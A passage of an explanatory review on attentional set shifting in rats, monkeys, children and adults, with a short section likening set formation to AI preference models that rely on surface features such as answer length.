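# Attentional set shifting: when learners abandon a once-reliable dimension, and what this predicts for AI preference models

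## How a set-shifting experiment works

In attentional set shifting, a learner stops judging things by a feature that is no longer useful and starts judging them by another that has become decisive. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s, mostly with simple choice problems in which one feature of the objects, such as their colour, determines which choice earns a reward. After a series of such problems, people and animals usually learn the next one more slowly if a different feature determines the reward. The finding may also be relevant to AI. Developers train many AI systems using models that score answers, and a scoring model can learn to reward an answer's length or layout more than its correctness.

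A rat chooses between two bowls, one of which has half a piece of breakfast cereal at the bottom. Each bowl has an odour and is filled with a material the rat can dig in. Over several problems, the rat learns that odour marks the food and that the digging material makes no difference. The experimenter then introduces new odours and new materials, and this time the material marks the food. The test measures how many more attempts the rat needs than it would have needed if odour had still marked the food. Birrell and Brown (2000) introduced this digging task in *Medial Frontal Cortex Mediates Perceptual Attentional Set Shifting in the Rat* to match one that already existed for monkeys and humans.

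A *dimension* is a way in which the stimuli vary, such as odour or digging material. An *exemplar* is one value on a dimension, such as cinnamon. An *attentional set* is a learned readiness to process one dimension before others, which the learner carries over to new stimuli. If the bowls now smell of sage and paprika, a rat with a set for odour already attends to the right property, while a rat that has learned only to dig where it smells cinnamon has no basis for choosing. Two dimensions can involve the same sense. In the version for marmosets, as Birrell and Brown point out, one dimension is a filled shape and the other is a pattern of lines drawn over it. They count as separate dimensions because either shape can appear with either pattern. A dimension can even be a property of meaning, such as whether a string of letters is a word.

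An experimenter can change the problem in several ways. In an *intradimensional (ID) shift*, the exemplars are new, but the same dimension determines the correct answer. In an *extradimensional (ED) shift*, the exemplars are also new, but a previously irrelevant dimension now determines the correct answer. In a *reversal*, the exemplars and the relevant dimension stay the same, but the rewarded and unrewarded exemplars swap roles.

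### The seven stages

In *Assessment of Intradimensional/Extradimensional Attentional Set-Shifting in Rats*, Tait, Bowman and colleagues (2018) found that 94 of 137 published studies used the same seven stages in the same order. The table uses exemplars from the paper's list to follow one rat that starts with odour as the relevant dimension.

| Stage | Odours | Digging materials | Food lies under |
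|---|---|---|---|
| Simple discrimination | cinnamon, ginger | sawdust in both bowls | cinnamon |
| Compound discrimination | cinnamon, ginger | coarse tea, fine tea | cinnamon |
| First reversal | cinnamon, ginger | coarse tea, fine tea | ginger |
| ID shift | sage, paprika | sand, grit | sage |
| Second reversal | sage, paprika | sand, grit | paprika |
| ED shift | turmeric, cloves | coarse shavings, fine shavings | coarse shavings |
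| Third reversal | turmeric, cloves | coarse shavings, fine shavings | fine shavings |

In the simple discrimination, the bowls differ only in scent. The compound discrimination adds the second dimension, the coarseness of the tea. Each trial now offers either cinnamon in coarse tea and ginger in fine tea, or cinnamon in fine tea and ginger in coarse tea. Coarse tea therefore holds the food on half the trials, so the rat gains nothing by attending to coarseness.

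At the first reversal, the bowls look and smell exactly as before, but the food has moved to ginger. The rat can discover the change only by finding no food in the bowl it chose. Knott, Whyte and colleagues (2024), in *“Blocking-like” effects in attentional set-shifting*, therefore expect a group of rats to score 0% on the first trial of a reversal, compared with 50% on the first trial of a problem with new exemplars, where the rat can only guess. Birrell and Brown treat a reversal as a special case of an ID shift, because the rat can keep attending to the same dimension. It has to give up a particular choice that used to be rewarded.

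The most important comparison is between the ID and ED stages, and the earlier stages exist largely to build the set. In the experience of Tait and colleagues, a rat needs at least two compound problems before the ID stage if the experiment is to detect any difference between ID and ED. To explain why the ID problem is easier even though its scents and materials are just as new, Rogers, Andrews and colleagues (2000), in *Contrasting Cortical and Subcortical Activations Produced by Attentional-Set Shifting and Reversal Learning*, point to accounts that divide the learning into two steps. The learner first finds the dimension that matters, then works out which exemplar of it brings the reward. The first step is already done at an ID shift, but at an ED shift the learner has to repeat it despite a bias toward the wrong dimension.

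A stage ends when the rat has made six correct choices in a row. A rat that guessed would have a (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%, chance of getting any given run of six trials right. On the first four trials of each stage, the experimenter lets a rat that has dug in the wrong bowl go on to the other one, so that it can learn what both contain. After that, a wrong choice ends the trial. Those four trials count towards the total, and leaving them out can hide the difference between ID and ED. Tait and colleagues cite one study that omitted them and found no such difference even in its control rats.

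The criterion is convenient but fairly crude. A rat that is guessing has about a 12% chance of meeting it at some point in the first 20 trials of a stage, because each new trial can start a new run. A rat that has learned can also fail to meet it. For example, if a rat makes five correct choices, one error and then five more correct choices, the stage continues even though the rat was right on ten of eleven trials.

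### Shift cost

*Shift cost* is the number of trials a learner needs to reach the criterion at the ED stage minus the number needed at the ID stage. Some experiments count errors instead of trials. Control rats in the experiment by Knott and colleagues needed an average of 15.21 trials at the ED stage of the standard task, 4.33 more than at the ID stage. The figures below are invented but close to real ones.

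| Rat | Trials at ID | Trials at ED | Shift cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 14 | 5 |
| B | 11 | 17 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| D | 13 | 18 | 5 |
| Mean | 10.75 | 15.25 | 4.5 |

The difference of 4.5 trials is large relative to the number of trials rats spent searching for the answer. Each count includes the six correct choices that end the stage. Without them, the average rat spent 4.75 trials finding the answer at the ID stage and 9.25 at the ED stage, nearly twice as many.

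The shift cost can also mislead, and it is hard to interpret without the two trial counts used to calculate it. Suppose a fifth rat takes 15 trials at each stage. Its shift cost is zero, but it was slow at the ID stage, which a set should have made easy, so it probably never formed one. A rat that took 10 trials at each stage would be a better candidate for unusual flexibility. Tait and colleagues note that researchers have explained a faster ED stage both as improved shifting and as a failure to form a set, and they want the ID result to inform the choice between these explanations.

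Experimenters also need to rule out other reasons the ED problem might be harder. If every rat moved from odour to digging material, a high ED score might mean only that materials are difficult to tell apart. Experimenters therefore usually start half the rats on each dimension, and in pooled data from several hundred control rats, the direction of the shift made no difference to either stage. Two digging materials with distinct smells would let a rat solve the "material" problem by odour, without shifting attention, so Tait and colleagues make their fine wood shavings by putting coarse ones through a food processor. Too much spice can also make the ED stage look too easy, because a very strong scent can attract attention whatever the rat has learned before.

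### The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test

The best-known test of shifting in people is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which David Grant and Esta Berg published in 1948. The person tested matches cards, one at a time, to four key cards and hears only "correct" or "wrong" after each match. *Long-Term Cognitive Outcomes of Esketamine Nasal Spray in Treatment-Resistant Depression*, a clinical study that used the test, lists the key cards as one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. A card with two blue crosses could go with the blue circles by colour, the green stars by number or the yellow crosses by shape. After ten correct matches in a row, the examiner changes the rule without saying so. Someone who keeps sorting by the old rule makes perseverative errors, and clinicians have long taken a high count of these as a sign of damage to the frontal lobes.

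However, a poor score can have several causes, and it doesn't show which one is responsible. Rogers and colleagues observe that the key cards stay on the table when the rule changes. The person must therefore stop attending to, say, shape in general, and must also stop favoring particular shapes that were rewarded, such as the star and the cross. The ID/ED task tests the first ability with an ED shift and the second with a reversal. The card test also requires working memory, because the person has to remember recent cards and verdicts to work out the new rule. The scores are also not especially stable. According to a meta-analysis cited in *Hot and Cool Executive Functions in Middle Childhood*, correlations between one sitting and the next generally range from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on which score is used.

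### When the old rule still pays

Keeping the old stimuli also makes slow learning hard to interpret. Suppose the rat in the bowl task has learned to choose cinnamon over ginger, and the experimenter now puts the food in coarse tea without changing anything else. A rat that still follows cinnamon gets the food when the choice is cinnamon in coarse tea against ginger in fine tea, but not when it is cinnamon in fine tea against ginger in coarse tea. The old rule still earns food on half the trials, and occasional reward can keep a habit alive. A slow learner may therefore be inflexible, or it may be responding to the rewards it still receives. Tait and colleagues raise this objection to maze and lever tasks in which rats switch between rules such as "turn left" and "approach the light". The card test has a milder form of the problem, because in a deck with every combination of four colours,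 shapes and numbers, colour and shape lead to the same key card on 16 of the 64 cards.

On *conflict trials*, the old and new dimensions lead to different choices, so these trials have to be scored separately. Medin (1973), in *Subproblem analysis of discrimination shift learning*, scored them this way for monkeys that had learned to choose by colour and then had to choose by form, with the old stimuli still in use. After the change, the rewarded stimulus stayed the same in one pair but switched in the other, the conflict pair. The table gives the proportion of correct choices. The combined column assumes that both pairs appeared equally often.

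| Block of ten trials | Unchanged pair | Conflict pair | Combined | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.36 |

In the first block, the monkeys chose the formerly correct stimulus 85% of the time on the conflict pair, so they were not guessing, even though their combined score of 0.52 looks like chance.

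The difference between the pairs also has a meaning of its own, provided the animals choose by dimension. Let *C* be the share of choices that the old dimension controls and *c* the probability that such a choice goes to the old favourite. Let *F* be the share that the new dimension controls, with probability *f* of being correct, and let the remaining choices be guesses. Then

- accuracy on the unchanged pair = *Cc* + *Ff* + (1 − *C* − *F*)/2
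- accuracy on the conflict pair = *C*(1 − *c*) + *Ff* + (1 − *C* − *F*)/2

Subtracting the second from the first leaves *C*(2*c* − 1). Since *c* cannot exceed 1, neither can 2*c* − 1, so *C* must be at least as large as the difference. On this reading, colour still controlled at least 73% of choices in the first block and at least 36% in the fourth.

Medin also argued that the monkeys were probably not choosing by dimension. Whenever colour controlled a choice, the monkeys' estimated preference for the colour they had previously favoured stayed near its maximum, even though choosing it had gone unrewarded many times. This contradicts any theory in which non-reward weakens a preference. Medin concluded that the monkeys did not treat the two pairs as a single problem, and a monkey that learns each pair separately has no attentional set to shift. Old stimuli can therefore distort the result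 both because animals have already been rewarded for choosing some of them and because an animal can relearn one pair without relearning the other.

The remedy is the *total-change design*, which Tait and colleagues credit to a 1968 methodological review by N. J. Slamecka. Every exemplar on both dimensions is new at the ID stage and new again at the ED stage, so no scent or material has a history of reward that could help or hinder the rat. The design needs at least six exemplars of each dimension. Choosing by the irrelevant dimension is still rewarded half the time, as it must be with two bowls, but this is true at both stages and so doesn't affect the difference between them. If the rat is still slower at the ED stage, it must have carried over something about odour in general rather than a memory of a particular scent, such as cinnamon.

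### Preference models

The AI counterpart of a learner with a set is a *preference model*, also called a reward model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, have a person or another AI system judge which is better, and train a model to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the usual formulation, the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a judge would prefer one answer to the other. Developers can then use reinforcement learning to adjust a language model so that its answers score higher, or they can have it write several answers and keep the one with the top score. The answers in a training pair differ in many respects at once. If the better answers also tended to be longer, a model could predict most of the judgments from length alone, much as a rat can find the food by odour without attending to what it digs in. Length, formatting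 and agreement with the user are *surface dimensions*, which are features of an answer's form that can predict preference but are not themselves quality. A preference model relies on a surface dimension to the extent that its scores change with that feature when quality stays the same. As with the monkeys, ordinary accuracy can conceal this, because a long correct answer beats a short wrong one whether the model scores by correctness or by length. Pairing a short correct answer with a long wrong one shows which of the two the model relies on more.

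## Experiments with healthy adults and children

The shift cost appears in adults and in children as young as three. Psychologists measured it intensively in the 1960s and 1970s, and later experiments have mostly tested what learners carry over from one problem to the next.

### The age pattern

A typical early experiment used pairs of objects that differed in shape, colour and position. Choosing the square might earn a reward, whatever its colour or position. Once a person chose correctly on eight of ten consecutive trials, the experimenter changed the rule, usually without saying so. After a reversal, the circle was correct. After a *nonreversal shift*, the objects stayed the same but another dimension determined the answer, so the red object might now be correct whatever its shape. A nonreversal shift is an ED shift that keeps the old exemplars.

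Sirois and Shultz, in *Neural Network Models of Discrimination Shifts*, take the following pattern from reviews published in 1967 and 1975.

| Age | Old stimuli stay in use | All stimuli are new |
|---|---|---|
| Preschool | Reversal and nonreversal shift equally fast | ID shift faster than ED shift |
| Over 10, including adults | Reversal faster than nonreversal shift | ID shift faster than ED shift |

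Reversals become easier than nonreversal shifts between the ages of 4 and 10.

The adult result would be surprising if people only memorized which object to choose. A reversal makes every old answer wrong, but a nonreversal shift makes only half of them wrong, because half of the squares were red. Adults still learn the reversal faster, which suggests that they have learned something about shape in general. The preschool result is harder to interpret, because a weak tendency to attend to shape might only just offset the extra answers children have to change. All-new stimuli remove this complication, and preschoolers, like adults, then learn more slowly when the relevant dimension changes than when it stays the same.

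Many psychologists used to believe that preschoolers find nonreversal shifts easier than reversals, a belief that goes back to studies Howard and Tracy Kendler began publishing in 1959. Reindl, Völter and colleagues review the objections to that evidence in *Exploring the development of attentional set shifting in young children* (2022). After the Kendlers' nonreversal shift, the two objects on a trial no longer differed on the old dimension. If both were squares, for example, a child could not choose by shape and was more likely to notice the new dimension. Children who had a reversal did not get this help. Some later studies also failed to reproduce the result.

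The theories of the period each explained part of the pattern. The Kendlers proposed that older children and adults silently categorize the correct feature, for example as "square", while preschoolers simply associate objects with responses. This predicts that preschoolers learn nonreversal shifts faster than reversals, which later evidence doesn't support. It also doesn't explain why an ID shift is easier, since categorizing a feature as "square" doesn't help a learner choose between a diamond and a star. Zeaman and House applied the two-step account, in which a learner finds the dimension before the exemplar, to people of every age. It explains the ID advantage, but it wrongly predicts that preschoolers, like older learners, learn reversals faster than nonreversal shifts.

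Tighe and Tighe thought that preschoolers respond mostly to whole objects, such as a red square, and are only beginning to separate their dimensions. New objects would remove the old associations and let this partial separation show, which could explain why preschoolers have an ID advantage but no reversal advantage. However, this theory predicts that preschoolers find nonreversal shifts easier than reversals. Sirois and Shultz suspect that adults rehearse each problem more thoroughly than young children do, and they tested this idea in neural-network simulations. Consistent with this, most preschoolers learn reversals faster than nonreversal shifts if they have had extra training on the first problem.

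### Three- to five-year-olds

The early experiments that used new stimuli averaged their results over children of different ages, so they couldn't show how the shift cost develops over the preschool years. Reindl and colleagues therefore built a version of the rat's digging task for children. The experimenter hid a sticker in one of two trays. Each tray contained a filling, such as red shredded paper or green sand, with an upside-down cup on top, and the child could look in only one tray per trial. Either the filling or the cup marked the sticker's location, depending on the child. The experimenter then replaced all the cups and fillings. The same dimension remained relevant for half of the children, and the other dimension became relevant for the rest.

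Of the 95 children, 50 learned the first problem within the 36-trial limit and went on to the second. The table gives their average results. The accuracy figures include all 50, but the trial counts leave out the few who never learned the second problem.

| Age | Trials, ID | Trials, ED | Correct choices, ID | Correct choices, ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.3 | 16.6 | 85% | 72% |
| 4 | 8.9 | 16.5 | 85% | 67% |
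| 5 | 11.0 | 22.1 | 79% | 70% |

Children of every age did better after an ID shift than after an ED shift. Across all ages, they chose correctly on about 83% of trials after an ID shift and 69% after an ED shift. Reindl and colleagues had expected the difference to be largest at age four, but they found no reliable effect of age. The gap in the number of trials grew with age, while the gap in accuracy was smallest among the five-year-olds. With only 6 to 11 children in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change with age. The results also cover only the children who learned the first problem, about half of those tested.

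The lack of an age effect contrasts with results from the Dimensional Change Card Sort, the usual test for this age group. An experimenter tells the child to sort pictures by one dimension, such as colour, and then by another, such as shape. Most three-year-olds keep sorting by the first rule, while most five-year-olds switch. Reusing the same colours and shapes seems to cause much of the younger children's difficulty. Reindl and colleagues cite pass rates for three-year-olds of 36% on the standard version and about 73% when the second set of cards has new colours and shapes.

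Another experiment they describe suggests that children can get stuck in more than one way. Hanania took three- and four-year-olds who had failed to switch rules and asked them to sort a third set of cards, again with new colours and shapes, by the second rule. Of them, 64% still sorted by the first dimension, as expected if they had a set for it. About a third now sorted correctly. These children had apparently been stuck on particular features, such as red and blue, and had no difficulty once these were gone.

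The tray task also gives little support to the idea that children need words to form a set. The children showed a shift cost even though none of them named a dimension when the experimenter asked how they had solved the problem.

### An exclusive-or problem

New stimuli make it obvious that something has changed, and a learner might respond to the novelty itself. Keeping the old stimuli brings back the problem of old answers. In *Models of Attentional Learning*, Kruschke (2009) explains how his 1996 experiment kept all the stimuli and still made the two kinds of shift comparable.

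People learned to sort eight stimuli into two categories. The stimuli varied on three dimensions, such as colour, shape and size, with two possible values on each. The first rule was an *exclusive-or* on two of the dimensions, so the category depended on the combination of their values. For example, red triangles and blue squares might belong to category A, and red squares and blue triangles to category B, regardless of size. A person who knew only the colour or only the shape would be right half the time.

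The rule then changed without a break, so that a single dimension determined the category. This was a formerly relevant dimension, such as colour, for one group and the formerly irrelevant dimension for the other.

| Stimulus | First rule | New rule: colour | New rule: size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big red triangle | A | A | A |
| Small red triangle | A | A | B (changed) |
| Big red square | B | A (changed) | A (changed) |
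| Small red square | B | A (changed) | B |
| Big blue triangle | B | B | A (changed) |
| Small blue triangle | B | B | B |
| Big blue square | A | B (changed) | A |
| Small blue square | A | B (changed) | B (changed) |

People learned the new rule much more easily when it used a formerly relevant dimension. Either new rule changes the answers for four stimuli and keeps the old answers for the other four, so the difference can't come from the amount of relearning or from how often the old rule is still rewarded. It can't come from novelty either, because people saw the same stimuli and used the same two categories throughout.

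The exclusive-or also rules out an explanation that applies to most shift experiments. In an ordinary first problem, the relevant dimension predicts the answer by itself, so learners may just prefer whatever has been correlated with success. In the exclusive-or, red stimuli belonged to category A half the time, and so did big ones, so neither colour nor size predicted the category by itself before the shift. Kruschke concludes that people had learned to attend to the two dimensions they needed and to ignore the third. Other results support the idea that people ignore the third dimension while learning the exclusive-or, since they learn it faster than a problem in which the members of each category resemble one another more but all three dimensions matter.

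One alternative explanation is difficult to separate from attention. A person who has learned the first problem may treat the big and small versions of each object as the same thing. The new colour rule keeps each pair together, because both red squares change category and both red triangles stay where they were. The size rule splits every pair, so the irrelevant shift could be harder because it breaks up groups that the learner has formed. But ignoring size and grouping the objects regardless of size may be two descriptions of the same process.

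### Where people look

Bru García, George and Robinson (2024), in *Test Performance in Optional Shift and Configural Acquired Equivalence Are Positively Correlated*, tested whether performance on the two tasks is related. Their experiments used an *optional shift*, which can reveal an attentional set without requiring anyone to abandon it. In one version, people learned which cartoon snakes were poisonous. For example, spotted snakes might be poisonous and striped ones harmless, whatever their tails. People then saw snakes with new skins and tails, such as a poisonous one with an oval pattern and an axe-shaped tail, and a harmless one with triangles and a rattle. Skin and tail now each predicted perfectly which snakes were poisonous, so people could use either.

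The test was a snake with the oval pattern and the rattle, and people received no feedback on their answers. A person who had learned equally about the new skins and tails would have no reason to favor either answer. In two experiments with 32 students each, people tended to answer by the dimension that had mattered in the first problem. They had formed a set that influenced what they learned about new stimuli, even though the other dimension would have worked just as well.

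In the second experiment, an eye tracker recorded how long the students looked at each part of the animals. They looked longer at the relevant dimension during the first problem and continued to do so when both dimensions were equally useful. The students who favored the relevant dimension most during training tended to show the strongest set in the later test, with a correlation of 0.41. Controlling for how well they had learned the first problems hardly changed the correlation (0.40), so faster learners don't account for it. The estimate is rough because there were only 32 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.66. Le Pelley and colleagues had found a similar relationship in 2011, but this experiment didn't manipulate where people looked, so it cannot show that looking caused the set.

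The same students also did a task that measured how strongly they grouped stimuli. They first learned about animals with four different tails, two of which always led to the same answers. They then learned that one of those two tails meant poison. Students who more consistently assumed the same of the other tail also tended to show stronger sets in the optional shift. The correlation was 0.39 in the first experiment and 0.54 in the second, and it remained at 0.38 and 0.44 after controlling for general learning performance. Bru García and colleagues take this as evidence of a common mechanism. The correlation doesn't identify that mechanism, but it makes it risky to treat attention and grouping as competing explanations of Kruschke's result.

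Choices in the optional shift also vary with age. In *Optional shift behavior in children and young and elderly adults* (1971), college-aged adults chose by the formerly relevant dimension more often than preschoolers did. The younger of two elderly groups performed like the students and the older like the preschoolers, although the two elderly groups did not differ reliably from each other.

### Sets that depend on the context

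An attentional set can apply in one context and not another. In *Contextual modulation of attention in human category learning*, George and Kruschke (2012) asked students to sort pairs of words, each an animal and a hand tool, into four categories. For example, only the animal might determine the category on a red screen, and only the tool on a green screen. The same pairs appeared on both screens, so a student who saw "raccoon" and "handsaw" had to attend to a different word depending on the background.

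The students then completed an optional shift with new animals and tools on each screen. George and Kruschke scored their choices on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 meant no preference for either dimension and 1 meant a student always chose by the dimension that had mattered on that screen. The average was 0.15, a small but statistically reliable preference that corresponds to following that dimension on about 57.5% of the test trials. A general liking for animals or tools couldn't produce this preference, because that liking would raise the score on one screen and lower it on the other.

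In the last stage, the same dimension became decisive on both screens. If it was animals, the students faced an ID shift on the red screen and an ED shift on the green one. Accuracy was about ten percentage points higher for the ID shift. Each student was learning both kinds of shift during the same period, so differences between groups of people can't explain this gap. The result comes from the 78 students who finished the experiment. Another 23 either failed to learn the earlier problems or ran out of time, so the effect may be different in people who find such problems difficult.

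Griffiths and Le Pelley found no effect of context in 2009. George and Kruschke suggest this was because each critical cue in that study appeared in only one context, so people had no reason to learn when to attend to it. They also acknowledge that people may have learned an explicit rule, such as "animals count when the screen is red". On either explanation, a person who stops using a dimension when the setting changes hasn't necessarily lost the attentional set, and it may return when the old setting does.

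The kind of stimulus also matters. *The sensitization and differentiation of dimensions during category learning* describes a case in which people did unexpectedly well after the relevant and irrelevant dimensions swapped roles. Its explanation is that the first problem had taught them to tell the dimensions apart. This helped only when the dimensions were hard to separate to begin with, as the brightness and saturation of a colour are. For such stimuli, practice on the first problem can help with the second, which may partly offset the difficulty caused by attending to the wrong dimension. The rat's odours and digging materials and the children's cups and fillings are much easier to separate.

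### How much adults differ

The largest of these studies, *A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting* (Talwar, Cormack and colleagues, 2024), measured how much the shift cost varies from person to person. It analysed online results from two samples of 731 and 762 adults. They did the ID/ED task from CANTAB, a set of computerized tests that researchers often use with patients. On each trial, they chose between two patterns, each made of a shape and some lines. The task has nine stages, with the ID shift at stage 6 and the ED shift at stage 8. People complete a stage by meeting the same criterion as in the rat task, but anyone who hasn't met it after 50 trials fails and stops there.

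The great majority of people made fewer than five errors on each of the first seven stages. At the ED shift, the number of errors rose and varied much more, and many people failed, even though everyone had been told in the instructions that the rule would change. Lines were relevant first in one sample and shapes in the other, so the difficulty doesn't come from one dimension being harder to see. In the second sample, 138 people, or 18%, never reached the last stage, most of them because they failed the ED shift. Another 532 made few errors throughout, 50 had trouble mainly with the ED shift, and 42 had trouble with both the ED shift and the reversal that followed it. The average increase in errors at the ED shift can therefore combine a small increase for most people with a very large one for a minority.

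To explain the differences, Talwar and colleagues fitted a reinforcement-learning model to each person's choices. It has two levels, one for the value of particular features and one for attention to dimensions. For the sample that started with lines, the value of a pattern is

value = *a* × (learned value of its lines) + (1 − *a*) × (learned value of its shape)

where *a* is the attention to lines, between 0 and 1. The pattern with the higher value is more likely to be chosen. After feedback, the model adjusts the two learned values and *a* in whichever direction would have reduced the error.

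Under these equations, a strong set changes slowly. The adjustment to each learned value is proportional to the attention its dimension receives, so for a person whose *a* is 0.9, the same error changes the value of a shape only one-ninth as much as the value of a set of lines. For a small adjustment, the change in attention is proportional to [*a*(1 − *a*)]², so at *a* = 0.9 attention shifts only about an eighth as far as it would if it were evenly divided.

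The attention level was essential. A simpler model that learned only about features predicted the same number of errors at the ID and ED shifts, because all the features were new at both. Its simulated errors at the ED shift correlated at 0.46 with people's actual errors, compared with 0.88 for the model with attention. The model with attention was less accurate for the final reversal, where the correlation was 0.67.

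People in the model differ in their learning rate, the randomness of their choices, and their *dimension primacy*, which is how strongly they attend to the first relevant dimension when the second one appears. At the average fitted primacy, *a* starts at about 0.86. The people who struggled with the ED shift learned more slowly, chose more randomly and had higher primacy than those who made few errors. Learning was especially slow among the 42 who also had trouble with the final reversal, and primacy was especially high among the 138 who stopped early. One person may therefore make errors at the ED shift because they learn slowly in general, while another may make the same number because they are still attending to the old dimension.

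Personal characteristics predicted only a little of this variation. People with more compulsive symptoms learned slightly more slowly and had slightly higher primacy (correlations of −0.13 and 0.12). Primacy also rose slightly with age (0.11). This seems at odds with the 1971 optional-shift study, in which the oldest adults preferred the formerly relevant dimension less than students did. But primacy describes attention near the start of the task, before the ID shift, whereas the optional shift tests whether a preference carries over to new stimuli.

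## Experiments with animals

Unlike people who took the CANTAB task, animals can't put a rule into words and don't know in advance that it will change. The experimenter also controls almost everything they learn about the test materials. Animals still learn a new rule more slowly when it depends on a different dimension than when it depends on the same one. The evidence for this is strongest in rats. In other species, the result depends heavily on which two dimensions the experimenter chooses.

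### Rats

Shepp and Eimas found a shift cost in rats in 1964, using visual stimuli. According to Birrell and Brown, those rats needed more than a week of training, at 25 trials a day, to learn to distinguish stimuli by pattern or shape. In the digging task, a rat learns all seven problems in a single session.

Birrell and Brown tested 24 rats, 12 controls and 12 with damage to the medial frontal cortex. The bowls could differ in odour, in digging material or in the texture of their outer surface, such as the front or the back of the same velvet. Each rat's problems involved two of these dimensions, which allowed six kinds of shift from one dimension to another. Two rats in each group made each kind. The day before the test, every rat learned one simple problem on each of the three dimensions, so the dimension that became relevant at the extradimensional (ED) stage was not entirely new.

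The rats learned the first problem in an average of eight trials, two more than the minimum. Both groups then learned the ID problem faster than the ED problem, although the damaged rats needed twice as many trials as the controls at the ED stage. No kind of shift was reliably harder than another, but with only four rats for each kind, the experiment would probably have detected only a very large difference.

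Tait and colleagues pooled the results of 375 control rats from 22 experiments, which nine investigators had carried out over 18 years. Eight of the experiments were unpublished, so the pool wasn't limited to results clean enough to publish. Most of the rats worked with two dimensions: 168 shifted from odour to digging material and 169 from digging material to odour. The direction of the shift didn't affect performance at either the ID or the ED stage. Adding texture as a third dimension made the first problems and the reversals harder, but it didn't change how much harder the ED stage was than the ID stage.

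The difference between the intradimensional (ID) and extradimensional (ED) stages was reliable. Its partial eta squared was 0.15, so the change of stage accounted for about 15% of the variation that other factors in the analysis did not explain. The test statistic reported with it implies a smaller share, about 2%, because it compares the difference with the variation across all seven stages. By either measure, rats varied a great deal around the average.

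In *Effects of lesions of the subthalamic nucleus/zona incerta area and dorsomedial striatum* (Tait, Phillips and colleagues, 2017), 14 control rats needed an average of 4.7 more trials at the extradimensional (ED) stage than at the intradimensional (ID) stage. None of them was faster at the ED stage. The standard error of the average difference was 1.0, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.7 trials across rats.

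### Is flexibility a trait?

In the pooled data, 99 rats took the whole test twice. The group averages hardly changed, and the difference between ID and ED was as clear the second time as the first. But the rats that had a large shift cost on the first test were not the ones that had a large cost on the second, so these results don't support calling a rat with a small cost flexible or one with a large cost rigid.

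Tait and colleagues report the agreement as a Cronbach's alpha of 0.15, on a scale where 1 means that repeated scores agree perfectly. For two tests with equally variable scores,

alpha = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

where *r* is the correlation between the first score and the second. An alpha of 0.15 therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08, so a rat's first shift cost would explain less than 1% of the variation in the second. The cost of a reversal was only slightly more stable, with an alpha of 0.3.

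The number of trials a rat needed at a given stage of the first test did not consistently predict the number it needed at any stage of the second, including the same stage. The trial counts were therefore unreliable themselves, and subtracting them can't be the main problem. Subtraction often makes a score less reliable, though, because the difference contains the noise in both numbers.

Luck strongly affects these counts because each test contains only one ID problem and one ED problem, and rats usually solve both quickly. At the ID stage, 17% of the 375 rats made no errors, which is possible only if the first guess is right. Bad luck can have a larger effect. A rat that makes five correct choices and then one error needs at least 12 trials instead of 6, and those six extra trials exceed the average shift cost. The control rats were also of one strain and had similar training, so any lasting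 differences between them may have been small.

Tait and colleagues conclude that the task does not measure a stable ability and that rats have no "flexibility quotient". The data support the first conclusion but don't establish the second, because rats could differ in flexibility in ways that one short test is too noisy to detect. To find out, an experimenter would need to give each rat many ID and ED problems and check whether its average on half of them agreed with its average on the rest. For now, a shift cost describes a group of rats under certain conditions. It works well for that purpose, and researchers have retested the same groups up to six times with consistent results.

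### Colour and shape in monkeys

Shifting was equally hard for the rats in both directions, but this is not a general rule. Baxter and Gaffan (2006), in *Asymmetry of attentional set in rhesus monkeys learning colour and shape discriminations*, trained eight monkeys to choose between coloured letters, digits and symbols on a touchscreen. A monkey might see a red A and an orange 1 on one trial, and an orange A and a red 1 on the next. In the first six problems, colour determined the reward for five monkeys and shape determined it for the other three. In the next three problems, the other dimension determined the reward. Every problem had new colours and shapes, and a monkey moved to the next problem when it chose correctly on 90% of a day's 50 trials.

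| Relevant dimension at first | Monkeys | Average errors, first problem | Average errors after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 5 | 187 | 117 |
| Shape | 3 | 217 | 18 |

Monkeys that had been choosing by colour found the first shape problem much harder than their last colour problem, but those switching from shape to colour had no reliable difficulty. Three animals are too few to rule out a small difficulty, but 18 errors make a large one unlikely.

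The monkeys that started with colour didn't learn their first six problems faster, which suggests that colour wasn't just easier to notice. Baxter and Gaffan prefer an explanation based on Wendell Garner's research on human perception. Garner found that people can sometimes ignore one dimension while judging another, but not the reverse. Listeners, for example, could ignore the consonant in a spoken syllable while judging its pitch, but they couldn't ignore the pitch while judging the consonant. If colour and shape have the same relationship, a monkey that chooses by colour can ignore shape, and it must overcome that habit when shape becomes decisive. A monkey that chooses by shape continues to process colour, perhaps learning that both a green A and a red A bring food, so it has no such habit to overcome when colour becomes decisive.

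On this account, whether learners have difficulty shifting to another dimension depends on whether they had been able to ignore it before the shift. Shifting between two dimensions can therefore be difficult in both directions, in one or in neither. Baxter and Gaffan point out that colour and shape are two of the three dimensions in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, so a person may sort by shape without ever having stopped attending to colour. This objection applies less to some versions of the task. Marmosets that chose between shapes with lines drawn over them did just as well when the irrelevant dimension changed, which suggests that they had been ignoring it.

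Baxter and Gaffan also offer a different interpretation of the rat results. A rat may sniff to identify an odour and use its whiskers to identify a texture. An ED shift could then be harder because the rat has to change how it explores the bowls, with no change in attention as such. To address this concern, Tait and colleagues mix the spices into the digging material so that the rat meets both dimensions in the same place. They know of no experiment that has directly compared this arrangement with one that puts the odour on the rim of the bowl.

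### Pigeons and sheep

In the rat task, the ED problem always comes after the ID problem, so interference from earlier problems could make it harder. An experimenter can avoid this by giving the two kinds of shift to different animals at the same point in training. Mackintosh and Little used this design in *Intradimensional and extradimensional shift learning by pigeons* (1969). At the time, they knew of only one animal study that had found ED shifts harder to learn than ID shifts, the 1964 experiment with rats.

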